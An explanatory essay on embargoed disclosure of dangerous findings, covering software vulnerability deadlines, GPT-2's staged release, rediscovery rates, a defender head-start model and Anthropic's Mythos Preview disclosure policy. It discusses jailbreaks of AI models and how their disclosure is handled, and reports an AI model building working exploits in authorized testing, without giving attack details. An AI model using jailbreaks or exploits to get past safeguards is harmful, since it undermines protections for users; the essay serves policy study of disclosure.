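# Time-delayed release of details about dangerous AI capabilities

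## What does it mean to release dangerous details on a delay?

Time-delayed release means announcing that a dangerous problem exists but keeping back, for a limited time, whatever would let a reader reproduce it, such as a prompt, a piece of code, a method or a sequence. These are the *withheld details*, and an agreed period of silence about them is an *embargo*. Security researchers developed the practice for software flaws. AI researchers have since adopted it, both when they learn that a system can do something dangerous and when they find a way around its safeguards.

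Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in widely used products. On 30 October 2026 it reported a flaw to Apple, and within days the report appeared in a public table, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. The entry lists the product as "macOS Frameworks", part of the software on Apple's computers, and the deadline for a fix as 28 January 2027. It doesn't include what the flaw is or how to exploit it.

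A finding of this kind comes apart into four layers:

- that it exists
- which systems it affects
- how it works, in outline
- the working artefact, meaning the code, prompt or file that does the damage

Each layer can come out on its own date. Project Zero publishes the existence of a flaw and the name of the product about a week after reporting it. Willis (2025), announcing this policy for the team, promised to hold technical details and demonstration code until the deadline. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing information about flaws after 45 days but, as Government Technology reported, still refused to publish attack code at all. Brian Martin, in USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), had already sorted disclosures in a similar way, into vague general notices, full technical information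 and working code. The four layers divide his general notice in two.

The split is useful because attackers and defenders want different layers. Google Project Zero (2019) argues that a notice such as "I just reported a vulnerability in the Android media server" gives an attacker almost nothing, since all complex software has flaws. But such a bare notice is also weak evidence. In *Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) complained that vendors dismissed vague reports as unreal and detailed ones as merely theoretical until somebody produced code. He also considered demonstration code the only way to check that a repair had worked. The most dangerous layer is therefore often the one that proves a flaw is real, which is a good reason to show it privately to whoever can fix the problem long before making it public.

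### Flaws in software and flaws in models

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, usually a programming mistake that testing missed. An *exploit* is working code, or a set of steps, that uses the flaw to do harm. A *patch* is the vendor's repair, and a *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no patch yet.

Schneier pictured the danger from a vulnerability as a curve over time. The danger is near zero while nobody knows of the flaw and climbs as word spreads. It jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an exploit, because people with no skill can then run it. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many users do not install it. He called the area under this curve the "window of exposure", and the dispute about disclosure is over how to shrink it.

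The *patch gap* is the time between when outsiders can read a fix and when users have installed it. Willis points to an earlier delay that makes things worse, in which a chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips include it in their own updates, leaving users exposed throughout.

The nearest equivalent of an exploit in AI systems is a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* works across many kinds of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers keep finding universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, and that companies can usually fix them once they know about them.

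An embargo "until the fix" has a clear meaning for a *closed model*, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer changes the safeguard on its servers and every user gets the change. The embargo may have no clear meaning for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download and run, because the developer can neither patch nor withdraw the copies.

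### What ends the wait

The simplest way to end a delay is to set a fixed date. A delay can also end after an event, such as a patch, a new safeguard, or a successor model on which the old technique fails, or when someone judges that the time is right. Policies in use tend to combine dates, events and judgement, as Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* does.

A vendor has 90 days from the report to get a patch to users. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no patch, the team publishes on day 90. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for up to 14 extra days, and if it gets them, the team publishes on day 120. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. The team has discretion over whether to grant the extra days, and can agree with the vendor to publish early.

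A fix can bring the publication date forward by weeks. In a recent case, Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft on 5 October 2026. If Microsoft had not fixed it, the flaw would have become public on 3 January 2027. Microsoft released a fix on 13 October, so the 30-day rule brought publication forward to about 12 November.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* leaves more to discretion. It sets a default of 45 days, which the centre will shorten for especially serious threats or when there is evidence of attacks, and lengthen when the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC's guidance on timing also gives it reason to favour early release when a vendor does not respond, acts in bad faith or denies the flaw.

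Withholding details is secrecy rather than a delay if nothing can end the wait. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the contracts some AI companies use when they pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved ones without express consent, and OpenAI's puts all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. The company might consent some day, but no date or event obliges it to.

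Delayed release restricts information about a model, whereas withholding a model restricts its use. A developer can keep a model off the market and still write freely about what it can do, or embargo the details of a jailbreak for a model that millions of people are using. The distinction blurs when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the file of weights is itself the working artefact.

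### How software security arrived at the deadline

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team in December 1988, soon after a self-replicating program invaded many defence and research computers. The team would have a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The agency reasoned that no single organisation could keep experts on every kind of machine, so someone had to connect the experts, the vendors and the people whose computers were at risk (DARPA, 1988).

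The centre became the place to send newly found flaws. Its staff verified each report, alerted the vendor, and published once a fix existed. *Coordinated disclosure* grew out of this practice. It means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

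At first, the process had no deadline. According to Schneier, vendors felt no urgency because CERT/CC would not publish until they acted. Some vendors threatened researchers who went public, and many flaws stayed unfixed for years.

The reaction was *full disclosure*, which meant publishing everything for everyone. Its main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Jeremy Rauch, who helped run the site that hosted the list, made the case for full disclosure in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999). He argued that supporters of secrecy assume the honest reporter found the flaw first, when attackers may have had it for months or years. And if one person has found a flaw, someone else probably has or will. This independent second discovery is called *rediscovery*, and it limits what any embargo can achieve. Rauch thought full disclosure was compatible with warning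 the vendor first, which many Bugtraq posters did and the list encouraged.

The critics also had evidence from Martin's USENIX article, which compared the publication dates of eight exploits from 1999 and 2000 with a record of defaced websites. Defacements tended to rise after each exploit was published. The magazine's editor added that intruders had broken into his home systems within two hours of one exploit's publication, while the fix took four. Martin still declined to conclude that publication did net harm. He pointed out that defacements are easy to count, while people who hold unpublished exploits break in quietly, sometimes for up to a year. That seems right, and it means his graph left out the harm done with unpublished exploits.

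In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the software vendors' case against publishing instructions for exploiting flaws. He wrote that five computer worms had caused billions of dollars of damage in a year, all using flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some worms reused the published code down to the file names. But he also noted that patches had been available beforehand, in some cases for as much as a year, so delaying publication until the patch was released would not have stopped those worms. His evidence supports never publishing working exploit code, but gives little guidance on when to publish other details.

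He and Schneier were closer on that narrower point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Schneier also thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and he favoured giving vendors advance notice. But he insisted that the notice have a time limit, and said a researcher should promise to publish in a few weeks "and then stick to that promise".

By then, CERT/CC had set its own limit on how long it would withhold details. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed. This gave vendors time to work on a patch but no longer let them block publication.

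Project Zero adopted the same arrangement but doubled the deadline to 90 days. According to Google Project Zero, its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes had taken over six months while some never came. The 90-day rule caused friction early on. The team added the 14-day grace period after it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft hadn't fixed by the deadline, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). It added the 30 days for users to install a patch in 2021 and began a trial of the early public notice in July 2025.

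The deadline appears to have worked. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted under the rule between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. These figures come from the team that designed the rule, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, but the contrast with the team's earlier experience is large. The team has made only ten exceptions in its history. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors.

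A deadline still doesn't guarantee a fix. On 3 November 2026, the team's table listed 44 findings that were within their 90-day deadline and six that remained unfixed after it had passed. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

AI developers and researchers have inherited this model. Anthropic has a disclosure policy for the flaws its models find, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house like CERT/CC for jailbreaks.

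### GPT-2, the first well-known AI case

The first prominent attempt to do something similar with an AI model came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model, tiny by current standards, was trained to predict the next word in text from the internet and could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and an accompanying technical paper described what the model could do and how it worked. But the company held back the full version, the training data and the training code, and released only a much smaller model, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

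OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months because it said it was worried that people could use the model at scale to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abusive social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
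| August | 774 million | A report on the staged release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again after six months but set no fixed date for ending the delay. Instead it used its judgement, weighing signs of misuse, demand for the model, and how soon others would publish something similar. In the meantime it gave selected research groups access to the larger versions under a legal agreement. This was an early instance of *tiered access*, in which only vetted applicants get the sensitive material.

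OpenAI had conceded at the start that some researchers could reproduce the work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, went ahead, though neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training a 1.5-billion-parameter copy at about $50,000 of rented computing. They released the weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own, and argued that the delay had depended on replication being difficult, which it was not. Of the four layers, OpenAI had published the outline, which was enough for others to rebuild the artefact.

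The delay produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

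OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in November. Other developers had already released larger models by then, and the company said it had finished the staged release partly to give the field a complete test case. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) drew more guarded lessons in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version, because motivated people could replicate the rest. They expected that the staging had mainly slowed attackers of low or moderate skill. They also regretted that developers knew so little about each other's plans, as they had been largely unable to find out how far the replications had progressed. The Brown students similarly complained that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions,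 without success.

It is hard to say whether the nine months prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with a delay that gave people time to prepare and with a model that was never very dangerous. The Brown copy is slight evidence for the second explanation, since an equivalent model was free to download from August and OpenAI's monitoring of public forums still found only talk of misuse. That monitoring could not detect what states or skilled criminal groups were doing. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had staged the release of a similar model there, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise because the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had none.

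## What does waiting achieve, and when does it do more harm than good?

While defenders get ready, a delay keeps an attack away from people who could not have worked it out themselves. If the delay has an end date, it also pressures whoever has to fix the flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) built an economic model of that pressure in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a body such as CERT/CC sets a protected period before publication, and the vendor decides when to release its patch.

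A software vendor and its customers have different interests. Suppose that finishing a patch a month sooner would cost the vendor $1 million and spare its customers $3 million in losses from attacks. Hurrying is worthwhile overall. But if the vendor bears only a fifth of its customers' losses, say through lost sales, hurrying saves it just $600,000, so it takes the extra month. Now suppose someone promises to publish the flaw at the start of that month. If the patch weren't ready by then, attacks would cost customers $10 million. The vendor's share would be $2 million, which is more than the cost of hurrying, so it finishes the patch early and the $10 million is never lost.

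The threat of disclosure works only if the vendor can meet the deadline. A deadline shorter than the time it takes to write and test a patch exposes customers without speeding up the fix, while having no deadline lets the vendor take as long as it likes. The best deadline is somewhere in between, and whether that is 90 days or some other number depends on how fast vendors and attackers can work.

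Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions for this kind of deadline to protect people:

- attackers do not already know about the flaw
- the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it
- turning a released patch back into an exploit takes long enough for users to install the patch

They think AI is weakening all three. AI agents let many people find the same flaw easily, and the time between a patch and an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

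The evidence on patching speed is mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release. Fixes came more slowly in 281 open-source projects on which Anthropic used the same model. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), the projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May 2026, and 97 fixes had gone in. That is about 6%, though many of the reports were probably only weeks old.

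### How likely is someone else to find the flaw?

A simple formula gives a first answer. Suppose other people find a flaw at a constant rate of *r* per month. The chance that nobody else has found it after *t* months is then:

exp(−*rt*)

If other people discover a flaw at a constant rate of 1.3% a month, the chance that none of them has found it after three months is exp(−0.039), or 96%. At 20% a month, it is exp(−0.6), or 55%. The lower rate is close to estimates from 2017. The higher one illustrates what could happen when many people search with similar AI tools.

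The formula assumes that nobody else knows of the flaw on day one, which the original finder can rarely confirm. It also counts every rediscovery as a failure, although many people who rediscover the flaw will report it rather than use it. If one in ten of them is an attacker, the rate of dangerous rediscovery is a tenth of *r*, so 20% a month becomes 2%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated how often different parties find the same flaw, using bug records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had been reported independently by two different parties. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. Naked Security reported at the time that the paper's first version had put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, and 15% a year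 is roughly 1.3% a month. The researchers lowered their estimates after discovering that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the duplicates in Chrome's records.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study from the US research institute RAND Corporation, reports a much lower figure. RAND examined 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and treated the collection as a stand-in for what a government might hold. In a typical year, other people had found and made public 5.7% of the vulnerabilities.

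| Flaws | Rediscovered within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within a year | 3-month figure if the yearly rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's collection | not given | 0.87% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% | 6.0% |

For Chrome and Android, assuming a constant rate of rediscovery badly understates the early risk, because over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. One likely reason is that some flaws are easier to find and so are rediscovered quickly. Another is that people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is public, which hides later rediscoveries and makes the yearly figure too low. Either way, a yearly average makes an embargo of a few weeks look safer than it is.

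Part of the gap between the studies comes from the kinds of flaws they examined. RAND studied flaws that people had kept for use in attacks, and these may be harder to find. Herr and colleagues also cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws. In those figures, people rediscovered the most severe flaws 16.9% of the time and the next most severe 28.1% of the time.

RAND's counting method probably lowered its figure too. New flaws entered the collection during each interval, so some had little time to be rediscovered before the count. RAND also estimates that a zero-day stays unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, about 13% would become public each year, more than twice the headline figure, though the two calculations may not count exactly the same events. Neither study could measure how often attackers found a flaw and kept quiet,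 which is the kind of rediscovery that matters most for an embargo.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for flaws found with AI, but open-source maintainers began describing a change in spring 2026. On 29 April Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, told a security mailing list that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) argued on the same list, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, refuse an embargo and fix it in the open. A poster promoting AI security tools objected that this would help attackers. The poster had sent about a dozen flaws to one large project without hearing of a duplicate, but Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer AI-generated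 reports.

Duplicate reports alone don't justify refusing an embargo. One other person finding a flaw is much less dangerous than everyone reading about it. Suppose maintainers could fix a flaw in one week in public or in three weeks under embargo. If the chance of rediscovery is 20% a month, the chance of anyone else finding the flaw during those three weeks is about 13%, whereas working in public gives every attacker a week to use it. Refusing the embargo makes sense if rediscovery is much faster, or if secrecy would stretch a week's work to several months. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reached a related conclusion from a model in which releasing an update itself discloses the flaw. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for zero-days costs the attacker little.

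The rate also depends on how much the announcement reveals. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep tested whether public models could find a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had already found. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty function in seven of eight attempts, though only after correcting a wrong first answer. GPT-5.4 succeeded in two attempts, and the best open-weight model in one. The models do far better with hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another company's test in which testers told the models which code to examine and what kind of bug to look for. Many cheaper open models then identified flaws that Mythos had found. A notice that names the file and the type of flaw, as well as the product, may therefore reveal most of what the embargo is meant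 to protect.

### What waiting costs

While the details stay secret, most of the people at risk can't act on them. An administrator who knew how an attack worked might switch off the affected feature or look for signs of a break-in. Other researchers may spend weeks looking for a flaw that someone has already reported. Bachmeyer points out that secrecy can also slow the repair, since fewer people can work on the fix or test it.

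Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. Anthropic reported that outside contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings 89% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls this impressive but incomplete, because AI systems that catch nearly every real bug also tend to report convincing flaws in correct code. Without the false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output, outsiders couldn't tell whether the published examples were typical. Outside firms later reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate flaws and found that 90.8% of those were valid, according to Help Net Security. That is reassuring if the 1,900 were a fair sample, but nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. The review does show that a company can have outsiders check its claims without publishing the details.

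Delaying publication also harms research. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, count scientific progress and economic growth among the benefits of openness. They add that published research lets outsiders see what AI labs are working on, which they need to know to hold the labs to account. Delay reduces these benefits even when publishing would help attackers more than defenders, so a delay that improves security can still do more harm than good.

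### When nobody can fix the weakness

Shevlane and Dafoe's main concern is that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments about publication from software security, where flaws are unusually easy to fix. They judge a publication by weighing how much it helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Defenders gain only if a remedy exists and can spread at reasonable cost.

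Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because a uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

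Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to patch. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful, widespread and impossible to fix with a software update. Automatic detection has limits too. In tests of Grover, a model built to write fake news articles, the articles its detector let through were harder to catch afterwards unless researchers retrained the detector on them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

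The argument for waiting is strongest where an AI system exploits ordinary social life. It is much weaker for a jailbreak of a closed model, since the framework behind the argument treats a fix that the developer can impose centrally as a reason to publish. "AI research" is probably too broad a category for a single rule.

If nobody can fix a weakness, a deadline for publishing the details loses its purpose, because it can't push a vendor to produce a fix sooner. Waiting can still be worthwhile if something else will change before the details come out, for example if detection will improve or the vulnerable systems will be retired.

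Researchers sometimes defend immediate publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual decision. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do, because nobody holds back if every group bases its decision on what the others will do. Their argument seems right for other researchers, who might also agree to wait, but it doesn't apply to attackers who would have found the method on their own. Their framework treats those attackers separately.

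### A head start for defenders

If attackers and defenders can find the same flaws with the same model, keeping one flaw secret gives defenders little advantage. Landolt and colleagues therefore consider delaying the release of the model itself, so that defenders get it first. They describe the decision as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker.

The lab moves first by committing to a release window, the number of rounds the attacker must wait for the new model after the defender gets it. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the model from both sides throughout.

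The defender and attacker then race for 48 rounds over one to three flaws, and each player takes one step per round. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually. Every step except shipping can fail, with a probability that depends on the model the player is using. The damage from an attack is proportional to the share of users who haven't yet installed the patch.

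For each possible window, the researchers solve the race by working backwards from the last round, assuming that both sides play as well as possible. The lab's score is the defender's result minus a penalty for each round of delay, and the best window is the one with the highest score.

Each round of the game represents a week. Industry data put the average time to fix a flaw at 63 days, so in the game another 11% of users install the patch each week. No data existed on the chance of completing a step in a week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances from benchmark results. This simulated panel gave Mythos Preview a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. For the much older GPT-4o, the estimates were 7% and 4%.

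When both sides had the same model, attack frequency rose as models improved, from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's overall result barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. With Mythos Preview, the panel's estimates imply that an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to build an exploit and a defender about ten to ship a patch.

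But the same arithmetic for GPT-4o gives the defender a small lead, about 35 weeks against the attacker's 39, so the longer list can't be the whole explanation. The panel's judgement that models had improved more at attacking than at defending also explains much of the result.

If the defender gets a head start with Mythos Preview while the attacker is still using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly 12 weeks on average and the defender still needs about ten. With two flaws, the best head start was 24 weekly rounds, which cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, it was 12 rounds. Anthropic had done something similar through Project Glasswing, which gave Mozilla and other selected partners early access.

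The 168-day window depends on how much each week of delay costs the lab, which isn't known from public data, so it should not be taken as a recommendation. The researchers chose a cost from the range in which the best window falls somewhere between zero and the maximum. The higher the cost, the shorter the best window. The more general finding, that some head start is better than releasing to everyone at once, held in 80% to 95% of trials when the researchers varied the panel's estimates.

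Those trials varied the estimates only as much as the five simulated experts disagreed. Since all five were the same language model, they could easily share the same mistakes. The results were most sensitive to how quickly defenders write and test patches, and the estimates of that speed look optimistic for many projects. Anthropic attributes the backlog of unchecked flaws to a shortage of people, which access to a better model doesn't directly solve. A defender with too few reviewers would gain less from the same head start.

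The contest is also zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and has no costs of its own. Landolt and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on harm, because real attackers have expenses and would attack less. That is reasonable for total damage, but it ignores how motives affect timing. A spy might use an exploit rarely to avoid discovery, while a criminal might rush to use one before the patch arrives. In another respect the game understates the harm, because the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. The researchers argue that neither simplification changes the case for a head start.

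The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker stays a generation behind for the whole window, with nobody leaking the new model and no rival lab releasing an equal one. Open-weight models now catch up within months, so 24 weeks may be too long. If attackers obtained an equivalent model after 12 weeks, the chosen partners would gain no further lead from the other 12, and the lab would still face the disadvantages of waiting. The game has only one defender, but in practice most defenders are outside any early-access programme. The second half of the wait could harm these defenders, because attackers would have an equivalent model while they still had no access to the lab's.

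## How are details withheld when AI finds flaws in software?

The best-documented case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that in about a month of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They withheld details of nearly all the flaws because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them.

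How much they revealed depended mainly on whether a patch existed. They described patched flaws in full, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 17-year-old one that let an attacker take over FreeBSD servers. For an unpatched flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, they gave the general type but not the program's name. They also reported working exploits for several browsers but left out the technical details.

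To show what the model could do without exposing anyone to attack, the researchers also gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. The researchers published two of these exploits, both for flaws that had been patched for over a year. Tests on old flaws are a reasonable substitute for secret evidence, but the model's training data may have described those flaws. In a few cases the model did refer to published accounts of how to exploit them.

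### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic has since shortened most of the time limits in its disclosure policy. The new limits apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027.

| | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Possible extension if a fix is on its way | 14 days | 14 days |
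| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Time without a reply before Anthropic brings in a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Usual wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

In April, Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the flaws they were holding back within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting them, which is the source of the widely repeated 135-day limit. The 45 days start when a patch is released. If a maintainer released a patch on day 90, Anthropic would publish the full details on day 135. With the 14-day extension, the patch could arrive on day 104 and the details on day 149, so the policy allowed a longer delay than the promise did. For serious flaws reported from January, the same calculation gives 60 days, or 74 with the extension.

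Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out when the company may depart from these limits. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for the 14-day extension. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, a body that connects people who find flaws with vendors, but this doesn't pause the deadline. The seven-day limit for flaws under attack applies regardless of how severe the maintainer thinks the flaw is, and Anthropic may add another seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix.

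Anthropic can also extend a deadline for an exceptionally complex repair or events outside its control. When the same weakness affects many projects, it aims to give every maintainer time to respond before it publishes. After a patch, it may shorten the wait before publishing details if they are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress. It may lengthen that wait if the patch is hard to install or the software is very widely used.

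A flaw's severity now affects the deadline, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating when it differs from its own. A maintainer could therefore get 45 days instead of 30 by rating a flaw medium instead of high, which creates an incentive to understate severity.

The wording is somewhat unclear about what a patch triggers. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out a contradiction in the earlier version. Under one clause, Anthropic would release details at the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but under another it would wait 45 days after the patch. Both clauses are still in the policy, with the new numbers. The most likely reading is that Anthropic can publish an outline once there is a patch and the full technical details later.

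Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as the main reason for changing the timelines. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days, because if one model can find it, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. It will still negotiate longer timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

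The new deadlines don't cover flaws that no human has reviewed, such as those found by OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that the company hadn't said what deadline those findings follow.

Anthropic has also loosened its rules for the partners that got early access to Mythos Preview. Since May 2026, they have been able to share what they learn with other companies, regulators, maintainers or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

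### Proving possession without revealing the flaw

Outsiders can't check a secret finding, so Carlini and colleagues published 15 *hash commitments*. Each is a short code computed from a file using a public formula called a hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code, or to make two different files with the same code.

Suppose a researcher's entire report is the text "abc". SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, turns this into a 56-character code beginning with e642824c. The researcher publishes the code in April and keeps the text secret. In August, once a patch is out, she publishes the text. Anyone can put it through the same function, compare the codes and confirm that she had the text in April. If she had changed even one letter since April, the codes wouldn't match.

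A real report has to be much harder to guess than three lower-case letters, because an attacker could try all 17,576 combinations and find the one that matches. Anthropic's later commitments cover a file that describes the flaw, its location and the steps to reproduce it, which nobody could plausibly guess word for word.

A matching code shows that someone had that exact file by the day the code appeared, but not that the file describes a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their files "could be empty". An empty file always produces a code beginning with 6b4e0342, which isn't among the 15, but a page of nonsense would produce a code that looked just as valid.

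Hashes also can't show that a flaw is severe or new. Garrity found several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and in one OpenSSL case another company, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Fifteen hashes can't support a claim of thousands of flaws, and even a long list could include hashes of several descriptions of the same flaw.

Someone could also commit to many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of hashes and promises never to remove one, so anyone can see which commitments it has withdrawn. But according to Anthropic (2026), the "date committed" in the ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. The best evidence of the date is therefore a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time.

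On 17 July the April announcement still showed all 15 codes without the documents behind them. That was within the promised limit for most of them, since a flaw reported on 7 April could stay secret until 20 August. But one code belonged to a report on a cryptography flaw that had become public on 7 April, so its document was due 45 days later, by 22 May. Anthropic may have published some of the same flaws in its ledger, but the ledger uses a longer hash and a standard file format, so a document that matches a ledger entry won't match an April code.

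### What Anthropic published when the deadlines passed

The ledger is part of a public dashboard that Anthropic launched in May. Each entry begins as a hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the entry also shows the flaw's severity and when the model found it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), once the disclosure period ends, the company adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and publishes the original file so readers can check it against the hash.

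The dashboard's totals have grown a great deal since Anthropic (2026) published the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
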